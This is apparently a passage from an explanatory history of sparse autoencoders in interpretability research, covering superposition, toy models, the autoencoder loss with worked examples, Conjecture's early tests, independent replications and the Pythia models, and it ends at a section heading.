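# Sparse autoencoder features: parallel discovery at Anthropic and among independent researchers

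## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It became prominent in autumn 2023, when two groups reported less than three weeks apart that it worked on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to Pythia, a family of models that anyone can download. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a tiny model that they had trained at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Only the Anthropic group had a leading AI company behind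 it, so the history of the method is also evidence about what inside access adds to such research. In July 2026, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, called sparse autoencoders the de facto standard for breaking a model's activity into understandable parts.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and changes that list layer by layer. The list it computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. Interpretability researchers mostly treat activations as points in space, so a list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

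Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of blocks connected by a running total, the residual stream. Every token has its own stream, which starts as the token's initial vector. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Both layers take their input from the stream and add their output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

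The neurons are in the MLP layer. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Anthropic's small model had 512 neurons in its MLP layer and 128 dimensions in its residual stream, a typical ratio of four to one.

The residual stream has no neurons in this sense. If you rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices on either side to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. In an MLP layer, the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. This makes the coordinates special, so an obvious way to study the layer is to look at what each neuron responds to.

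Interpreting neurons individually sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in their model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic. An observer who sees the polysemantic neuron in their model activate cannot tell which kind of text is present, and must check many other neurons to follow what later layers do with the information.

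### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain polysemantic neurons as a result of models representing more properties of their input than they have neurons. They assume that a model represents each property, such as being in Korean, by a direction in activation space, called a feature. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present.

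It is harder to say which properties count as features. Including every function of the input is too broad, and including only properties that humans understand would exclude concepts that a model has learned but people have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

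A layer with fewer dimensions than there are useful features cannot give every feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. According to the superposition hypothesis, the layer still represents them all by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in toy models, which left open whether large language models work the same way.

Two dimensions are enough to see the idea. A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, but suppose a model has to represent three features there, each by a direction of length one:

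- academic citations: (1, 0)
- HTTP requests: (−0.6, 0.8)
- Korean text: (−0.6, −0.8)

When the HTTP request feature has strength 2, it produces the activation 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6). The first coordinate alone doesn't reliably indicate what the text contains, because all three features affect it.

An activation alone doesn't determine which features produced it. The same point (−1.2, 1.6) also results from citations at strength 1.2, HTTP requests at 3 and Korean text at 1, and from infinitely many other mixtures. The ambiguity disappears if strengths are never negative and no more than two of the three features occur together. Every point in the plane then has exactly one explanation, and for (−1.2, 1.6) it is an HTTP request alone. Sparsity matters because knowing that most features are absent from most text makes up for the missing dimension. Mathematicians call the general problem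 compressed sensing. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains that when features seldom combine, some regions of the space stay nearly empty, and the network can use them to store further features.

A large model's activation space has room for far more features than a plane. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Features that are only almost perpendicular can interfere, because one active feature makes every overlapping feature look slightly active too. Sparse features seldom interfere because they are seldom active together, and functions such as ReLU can remove small errors.

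A neuron can also become polysemantic without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is active for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is active for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. This argument, along with failed experiments, persuaded the Anthropic team that forcing a model's neurons to be sparsely active would not make the neurons interpretable. The alternative was to train a model in the ordinary way and decompose its activations afterwards.

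### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning is the task of finding a set of directions such that each data point is a weighted sum of only a few of them. Both the directions and the weights are unknown at the start. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond.

Exact solutions are infeasible for large problems, so researchers use approximations. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods before choosing the sparse autoencoder, which is among the simplest and can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a more powerful method might find features that the language model cannot use. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking out features.

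The network has one hidden layer. Write *a* for an activation with *n* numbers and *m* for the number of features to learn. In Anthropic's version, with the symbols simplified, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

and the decoder computes

â = Df + b.

Each row of the matrix E corresponds to one feature and produces a number that is large when the activation points in that row's direction. The numbers in *c* shift the threshold at which each feature becomes active, and ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. This gives *f*, the list of feature activations. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results. The network also learns a vector *b*, which it subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The ratio *m*/*n* is the expansion factor, which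 ranged from 1 to 256 in Anthropic's experiments.

Training adjusts E, D, *b* and *c* to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one, summed over all coordinates. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, a wide hidden layer could rebuild every activation from a large and meaningless mixture of features. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The number of active features would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but it changes in jumps, and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so people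 or other language models examine what each one responds to after training.

Cunningham and colleagues left out *b* and used one matrix for both encoding and decoding, so the direction that detects a feature is also the direction that rebuilds it. Sharing the matrix halves the memory the autoencoder needs. It did not hurt results on the residual stream, though they saw some loss of performance on MLP layers.

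The three directions in the plane can serve as a worked example. Suppose an autoencoder has learned them exactly, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has *b* and *c* equal to zero. For the activation (−1.2, 1.6) it computes:

| Feature | Direction | Match with (−1.2, 1.6) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations | (1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| HTTP requests | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| Korean text | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.56 | 0 |

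The decoder multiplies the HTTP direction by 2 and returns (−1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction from a single active feature.

The autoencoder is less accurate on a text that contains both a citation and an HTTP request, each at strength 1. The text's activation is (0.4, 0.8). The encoder gives 0.4 for each of the two features, because each lowers the other's value by 0.6, and the decoder returns only (0.16, 0.32). Separate encoder weights can correct some of this error. An encoder row of (1, 0.75) gives the correct value of 1 for the citation in this text and still gives 0 for an HTTP request alone, but it misses a citation that occurs with Korean text at equal strength. Bricken and colleagues found the same kind of tilt in their trained autoencoders, where features with similar directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart.

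### Shrinkage and dead features

The L1 penalty has a side effect. In the example the HTTP feature has a true strength of 2. If the autoencoder rebuilds it at strength *x*, the squared error is (2 − x)², and with λ = 1 the penalty is *x*, so the loss is

(2 − x)² + x.

At x = 2 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 2. At x = 1.5 the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, so the loss is 1.75, the lowest possible value. Training therefore reduces the feature to 1.5. More generally, it reduces a lone feature of true strength *g* to g − λ/2, or to zero if *g* is less than λ/2.

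*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this effect, called shrinkage, as a systematic underestimate of feature activations that does not necessarily make the features sparser. If directions could have any length, the autoencoder could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of every direction and halving its activation. Both 2023 teams therefore fixed the length of every direction at one.

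Later designs avoid the L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses a rule called TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Because this fixes the number of active features in advance, the loss needs only the reconstruction error. Bal compared the two designs on a toy model whose true features were known, holding fixed which features were active and refitting only their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the autoencoder with the L1 penalty and changed by 0.05% in the TopK one. The arithmetic predicts this contrast, but the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model.

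Some learned features never or almost never activate. These dead features tend to stay dead, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient, so training cannot correct it. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features were dead without countermeasures. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer working features than its nominal size suggests.

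Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling. At four points during training, they reinitialized features that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, using activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. The OpenAI team changed the initial weights and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of the 16 million features in its largest dictionary were dead.

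### Four kinds of access

Training a sparse autoencoder requires running a language model and recording its activations, which an AI company's ordinary customers cannot do. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no known closed model that provides its internal states, whereas an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, provides all of them. Outsiders can therefore still take part in this research by using open-weight models. "Access" can mean several things, and a researcher may have one kind without another.

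The most basic requirement is access to the parameters of a language model. A researcher can download a model or train a small one, and either is enough to test whether the method works at all. Anthropic's 2023 experiments used a one-layer model, which the team trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, to make the work easier to reproduce.

Access to the parameters of a production model, one that a company serves to customers, is much rarer. If the model is closed, only the developer's staff have it by default. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets users send inputs and study outputs, from white-box access, which includes weights, activations and gradients. It also describes an intermediate arrangement in which outsiders can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Developers have a reason to be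 cautious, because activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out. Restricted interfaces and visits to the developer's premises reduce that risk, so outsiders are limited more by lack of permission than by technical difficulty.

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model can require large computing resources as well as access to the model. Bricken and colleagues considered an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 100 for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons. Its encoder and decoder would each hold 10,000 × 1,000,000 numbers, for a total of about 20 billion parameters. The researchers thought that training it might cost more than training the language model had. Someone who has downloaded a large open model may therefore be unable to afford such an autoencoder,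 and renting more hardware does not provide access to a closed model.

Finally, researchers inside a company can learn from colleagues' unpublished results, such as which methods have failed, which settings work and what another team has recently found. The Anthropic researchers knew before publishing that sparse architectures and standard dictionary learning had disappointed them. A company can share this kind of knowledge without sharing model parameters, and the team shared some of it by discussing preliminary results with several outside researchers before publication. The 2024 paper on audits has a related category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers methodological details, documentation and internal findings.

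A team at a large AI company may have all four, which makes it easy to credit a result to the wrong one. To assign credit for each step from the toy models of 2022 to the features in today's Claude models, we have to identify which of the four the researchers used and which they needed.

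## Toy models and the first public reports, September 2022 to July 2023

### Sparse coding before 2022

Sparse dictionary learning is about 25 years older than the two papers of autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues credit the idea to a 1997 paper by the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, whose method learned a set of elements from natural images. Most of these elements looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, which many cells in the visual cortex also respond to.

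Language researchers later applied sparse coding to word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to every word. "Apple" has the same vector whether it means the fruit or the company, so the vector has to mix the two meanings. Dictionary learning can separate them. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, give an example from this earlier work:

apple = 0.09 dessert + 0.11 organism + 0.16 fruit + 0.22 mobile and IT + 0.42 other

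Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, extended the method to a transformer. They wanted to visualize what BERT, an openly available Google model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, represents. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, they expected a direction that appears in an early layer to persist in later ones, so they fitted a single dictionary to the activations of all layers together. They say such a dictionary typically has more elements than the activations have dimensions. The word "superposition" in their paper's full title means only a weighted sum.

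Their procedure alternated between finding the sparse, non-negative weights that best rebuilt a batch of 200 activations and slightly adjusting the dictionary to suit those weights. It had no encoder, so finding the weights took up to 1,000 rounds of optimization for each batch, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs one pass through its encoder. Training still took only about two days on one consumer graphics card.

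One element of the dictionary responded to the word "left". In the lowest layer, its strongest activations included references to left hands and left-wing politics, but by layer 4 they were all for "left" in the sense of departing. Yun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the verb from other uses given only this element's activation at layer 4. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5%, against 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The comparison somewhat favors the simple classifier, which had to handle only one word. Another element responded to measurements given in two units, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations fitted that pattern in layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10.

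Researchers had therefore published examples of interpretable directions in a transformer by 2021. But Yun and colleagues mostly judged these directions by their strongest activations, which can make a direction look more interpretable than it is. They also did not test whether changing a direction's strength changed BERT's output.

### Anthropic's toy model

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so nobody can check directly whether the model stores more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in September 2022 by inventing the features themselves. Their input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, each of which is the strength of one feature. Every strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

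h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance that the researchers chose:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The arrangement is a sparse autoencoder turned inside out: the network starts from many features and has to crowd them into an activation.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the *m* most important features, gives each its own direction and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it can store more features when they are sparser. In one experiment the researchers gave the network five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in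 opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the smallest case, the network has one dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability *p* = 1 − S. It can use that dimension for the first feature and always guess the average value, p/2, for the second. It then makes no error on the first feature, and its expected squared error on the second is p/3 − p²/4.

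Alternatively, it can store both, with W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.7, then h = 0.7. The outputs are ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, which match the inputs exactly. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.7, an error as large as the feature itself. When both features are present, they partly cancel, and the squared error averages 1/3. Both are present with probability p², so the expected squared error is p²/3.

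| Probability that a feature is present | Error if one feature has the dimension | Error if both share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing becomes the better choice once *p* falls below 4/7, though the calculation leaves out some other arrangements.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the same two-feature problem while varying the sparsity and the second feature's relative importance. They trained ten networks for each combination and discarded the worst. The second feature was not represented, shared the dimension or took it over, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. The researchers compared this to a phase change, such as water freezing. If the comparison holds for larger networks, superposition should disappear completely under some conditions, which gave them some hope of building models without it.

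### Geometry and computation

To study larger arrangements, the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction vector and Ŵᵢ is that vector scaled to length one. The denominator adds up the squared dot products of Ŵᵢ with every feature's vector, including Wᵢ itself. If three vectors of length one are spread evenly around a plane, every pair has a dot product of −½. The denominator is then 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2, so each feature has two thirds of a dimension. The earlier example of citations, HTTP requests and Korean text is close to this arrangement.

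The measured fractions clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a regular shape. Each feature had half a dimension in an opposite pair, two thirds in a triangle, three quarters in a tetrahedron, two fifths in a pentagon and three eighths in a square antiprism. Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The researchers suspected that the geometry was too elegant to be general and partly reflected their particular toy model.

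Features in a real model differ in frequency and often occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon rarer, the pentagon stretched at first. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs made up of the other four features. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. With even less room, the network stored only their combination. A method that uses only the activations cannot separate two features that the network has already merged, which limits any later attempt at decomposition.

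Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them, and a language model has to do both. The researchers trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, first a few neurons and then all of them became polysemantic. At intermediate levels of rarity, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, as layers in many real networks do. The researchers expected superposition to occur in real models but were much less sure that the geometry they saw in toy models would.

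None of this work required the resources of an AI company. The network with 400 features has about 12,400 parameters, few enough to train easily on an ordinary computer, and Anthropic published notebooks that reproduce some of the main diagrams. Kshitij Sachan at the non-profit Redwood Research, Tom McGrath at DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI each replicated parts of the results before publication. They wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, and seeing that draft early was their only advantage over other outsiders. Wu and Mossing found the results surprisingly easy to reproduce. McGrath also solved the two-feature case exactly and found an arrangement that the Anthropic team had missed, in which both features point the same way.

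### Three strategies against superposition

The Anthropic team wanted to overcome superposition mainly for safety reasons. A complete list of the features a model uses would help show that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone. In a model without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, so a list of neurons would also be a list of features. With superposition, no such list is available, and even simple checks become unreliable because unrelated features can have similar directions.

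One of the three strategies Elhage and colleagues proposed was to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations achieved this but raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large for a language model, because many of its features are extremely rare. Their example was a model's knowledge of little-known people, such as some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably occur less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would almost always be inactive, so superposition lets a model behave like a much larger one.

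However, a mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token, so idle neurons use little computation. Such a model should gain less from superposition, and the researchers thought competitive models without superposition might still be possible.

Another strategy was to train the model in the ordinary way and use sparse coding to find its features afterwards. This doesn't affect the model's performance, but researchers don't know in advance how many features to look for, and training has already fixed the amount of superposition. For a large model, the data would be a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer. Elhage and colleagues called this a major engineering challenge that AI companies' existing training systems did not address.

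The remaining strategy was a hybrid that changed the model just enough to make the later decomposition easier. *Toy Models of Superposition* argued that a small reduction in superposition should barely affect performance, because ordinary training stops near the point where slightly more or less superposition makes no difference to the loss. Anthropic later tried all three strategies.

### Conjecture's test with known features

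Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran the first public test of a sparse autoencoder as a response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported it in December 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They described the results as preliminary and published them early so that others could build on them. Trenton Bricken, later a lead author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, was among those who had commented on the text.

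They started with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, one for each feature, and produced about 15 million activations by adding together an average of about five features at a time, each with a random strength. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and correlated the features' probabilities of being present. Random directions in so many dimensions are about as spread out as the ones a trained network would use.

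The autoencoder was almost the same as the one Anthropic later used. Nothing in its loss rewards finding the true directions, so it might have found a different dictionary that rebuilt the activations equally well. Sharkey and his colleagues were slightly surprised when it recovered the true one. The result showed that one of the simplest methods available was good enough, at least on artificial data. It also had theoretical support, because a textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma contains a proof that minimizing an L1 penalty can recover such directions.

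### Measuring recovery

To measure recovery, Conjecture used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For every true feature, the measure takes the highest cosine similarity with any learned feature, and it then averages these values. With *k* true directions gᵢ and learned directions dⱼ,

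MMCS = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ).

Suppose the true features are the three directions from the earlier example, and an autoencoder has learned (1, 0), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1). Since all the directions have length one, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

| True feature | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, −1) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations (1, 0) | 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
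| HTTP requests (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.96 | −0.8 | 0.96 |
| Korean text (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The MMCS is (1 + 0.96 + 0.8)/3 = 0.92. It does not depend on the order of the learned features, which is useful because an autoencoder can learn them in any order.

The measure also misses some errors. Adding a meaningless fourth direction, such as (0, 1), would leave the score at 0.92, because no true feature has it as its best match. The score can also stay fairly high when the autoencoder has merged two features. A dictionary with only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cannot distinguish HTTP requests from Korean text, but it still scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.73. This is less of a problem in 256 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. With 512 random learned features, the best match for a true feature would average only about 0.2, so a score close to 1 is strong evidence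 that the autoencoder has recovered the true features.

The autoencoder recovered features well when the L1 coefficient was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, and less well outside that range. If the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately, but with the wrong features. Low reconstruction error alone is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Dictionary size mattered less than the penalty, as long as the dictionary was large enough. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true number of features recovered nearly all of them.

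Larger dictionaries seemed to need a stronger penalty, at least partly because the researchers averaged the feature activations over the whole dictionary instead of adding them up. If the activations add up to 2, the average in a dictionary of 512 features is 2/512. Adding another 512 inactive features halves that average, so the coefficient has to double to have the same effect. The range from 0.03 to 0.3 therefore does not carry over to autoencoders that use the sum. Sharkey later called the averaging a mistake that had made good settings harder to find, and recalled that Logan Riggs Smith had identified it while working on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

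The researchers also tried to obtain sparse features by adding random noise to the input and training the network to remove it, a method based on earlier work by Bricken and others. This recovered the true features too, but slightly less accurately and only within a narrower range of settings.

### Results on a six-layer language model

Real language models have no known features to compare against, so Conjecture's researchers used the artificial data to develop three indirect signs that an autoencoder had the right size and penalty.

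The simplest indicator was the number of dead features. On the artificial data, almost none appeared until the dictionary had more entries than there were true features, so their appearance might signal that the dictionary was big enough. The researchers also looked for settings where both parts of the loss stayed roughly constant as the penalty rose, because these settings recovered the true features.

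The last sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, though the reasoning behind it was shaky. The MMCS between a dictionary and larger ones was expected to peak when the smaller one had the right size, because dictionaries that have found the true features must resemble each other, while those that have failed will probably differ. On the artificial data, however, the agreement appears to have been highest for a dictionary only half the true size. A small dictionary may learn just the most common features, which any larger dictionary will also find.

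The team then trained its own small transformer on Wikipedia text. It had six layers, 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Autoencoders trained on its MLP activations gave disappointing results. No dead features appeared even in the largest dictionaries, and the loss showed no clear peak that would indicate the right size. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, which would not happen if they had all found the same true set.

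The experiment could not distinguish between several possible explanations. The dictionaries might have been too small or trained too briefly, or the activations might have contained noise that the artificial data lacked. The artificial data might also have had too little superposition, or directions of the wrong kind, since MLP activations are mostly positive and the artificial directions were spread over the whole space. A more troubling possibility was that real models have no fixed directions to find, and that each feature covers a range of directions.

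### The cost warning

Taken at face value, the absence of dead features meant that the model represented more than 100,000 features, or almost 400 for every dimension of its residual stream. Conjecture called the evidence for this very weak and tentative, but said that if the ratio was right, or grew with the size of the model, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models had. Inspecting a model repeatedly during training would cost even more. The researchers had already needed to store many activations and train autoencoders many times larger than the layers they were studying. They concluded that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive.

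The estimate was less reliable than the warning it supported, because the number of dead features depends on the training method as well as on how many features there are to find, as OpenAI's later work confirmed. An autoencoder that has not trained long enough may also keep many surplus features that would eventually die. Sharkey came to believe that insufficient training was the main problem, and regretted publishing a specific number because many readers took it too seriously.

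Elhage and colleagues had also expected dictionaries a thousand times larger than the layer, which was another reason for concern about the compute required. Bricken and colleagues later made a similar point about compute.

### The April 2023 update

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did further work in January and February 2023 and published it on 30 April as slides titled *Minor sparse coding update*. They made the artificial data harder by raising the number of true features per dimension from two to eight, with 512 features in total. They also used an easier language model, which still had six layers but had only 16 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP layer.

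The two sets of results now looked much more alike. The MLP layer the researchers studied seemed to have between 512 and 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 per dimension of the residual stream, far fewer than the earlier estimate of almost 400 per dimension. From a labelled sample, they estimated that about 600 of the features were easy to label. A model this small may have few features because it has learned little, so the lower ratio does not show how many features a larger model has. The method's success on a real transformer was more encouraging, since it made insufficient training a likely reason for the earlier failure.

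The slides describe 31 features sampled at random, which gives a fair impression of the dictionary. Some are very specific. One responds to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to decimal points in inequalities, and another to the 9 in years that begin with 19. A broader feature responds to patients and other individuals in medical texts. Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responds both to references to equations and to fragments of words about the brain. They suspected that another was dead.

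Several features without this mark also look mixed. One responds to the word "parking" and the token "Im", and another to the token "rational" and words about terrorism. The researchers labeled the features themselves from the texts that most strongly activated each one, so a different group might have counted differently. They also did not compare the features with the model's neurons. Their next steps included showing that the features were more monosemantic than neurons or random directions, finding a way to label features automatically, and editing the model by turning features on or off or swapping them.

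### Replications and automated scoring, June and July 2023

The original code was proprietary, so anyone who wanted to build on the report first had to write their own. On 2 June 2023, a group of independent researchers published a replication of the experiments on artificial data, with code that anyone could use. They were preparing for SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Sharkey had answered their questions. They reproduced the main plots, including the number of dead features and recovery at different dictionary sizes and penalties. Bricken, by then at Anthropic, and Adam Shai had also replicated the work.

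Here too, outsiders did not need the parameters of any company's model. They lacked a small company's code, but replaced it using a public description and some help from its authors. A second replication, on 16 June, covered small transformers. Several of the people involved later wrote the September 2023 paper with Cunningham. Cunningham and colleagues say the Conjecture report motivated that paper. Sharkey supervised the project and later estimated that his report had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and four months.

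On 5 July, one member of the group reported more than 600 monosemantic features in a small language model and described the finding as tentative. This figure is easily confused with the April one, which was an estimate extrapolated from a small labelled sample. Both depended on people reading examples and deciding whether they had something in common. This is slow, and researchers who hope to find clean features may be too ready to see them.

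Automated scoring offered a way around this. OpenAI researchers had introduced it in May 2023 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older open model, and on 17 July the independent group reported that features found by sparse coding scored better than the alternatives they had tried. Cunningham and colleagues later described their version of the procedure in detail:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of public web text, record how active the feature is on every token, and convert the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
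2. Choose the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 with the values, and ask it to describe what activates the feature.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the values for ten other fragments, of which five activate the feature strongly and five are chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual values, which is the feature's score.

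A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the feature scores about 0. Suppose a feature responds to apostrophes and quotation marks but not to commas, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to punctuation. On four tokens (a word, a comma, an apostrophe and a quotation mark), the actual values are 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the predicted values are 0, 10, 10 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.58. An intermediate score can therefore come from a monosemantic feature whose description is slightly too broad, or from a polysemantic feature that no short description fits.

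The group studied open language models but depended on OpenAI, a commercial company, for this part of the work. Scoring requires the probabilities that the predicting model assigns to its possible answers. OpenAI's public interface returned these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so Cunningham and colleagues had to use the weaker model for predictions. OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-4 for both steps.

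The procedure let researchers compare sparse autoencoders with other methods on many features at once, without relying on the people who had trained the autoencoders to judge the results. But it tests only whether a description predicts when a feature is active. A feature could score well and still have no effect on the model's output. Testing for an effect requires changing the feature while the model runs and measuring how the output changes.

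## September 2023: features in the open Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Pythia models, scoring features automatically and changing them while the model was running. They published the results on 15 September 2023. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs Smith were the main researchers and had spent about four months on the project. Their co-authors were Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey, who had moved from Conjecture to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

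### The Pythia models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models in spring 2023 so that anyone could study how language models develop during training and how they change with size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pythia* that earlier research on these questions had overwhelmingly used private models or private checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

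The Pythia suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. It published 154 checkpoints of every model under a permissive licence, along with the training data, the code and a tool that reproduces the exact order of the data during training.

Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency between the model sizes over performance. They also gave Pythia one matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and another to turn vectors into predictions at the end. Some models use the same matrix for both, but Pythia's are separate because earlier work suggested that this makes a model easier to interpret.

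Cunningham's team used two of the smaller models:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 24 |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 512 | 1,024 |
| Parameters, not counting the token matrices | 19 million | 302 million |

EleutherAI trained each Pythia model on 32 high-end graphics cards, which few independent researchers could have afforded. The team avoided that expense by downloading the models. Their results were also more convincing than results from a custom-made model would have been, because nobody had designed Pythia to suit sparse autoencoders.

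### Training the dictionaries

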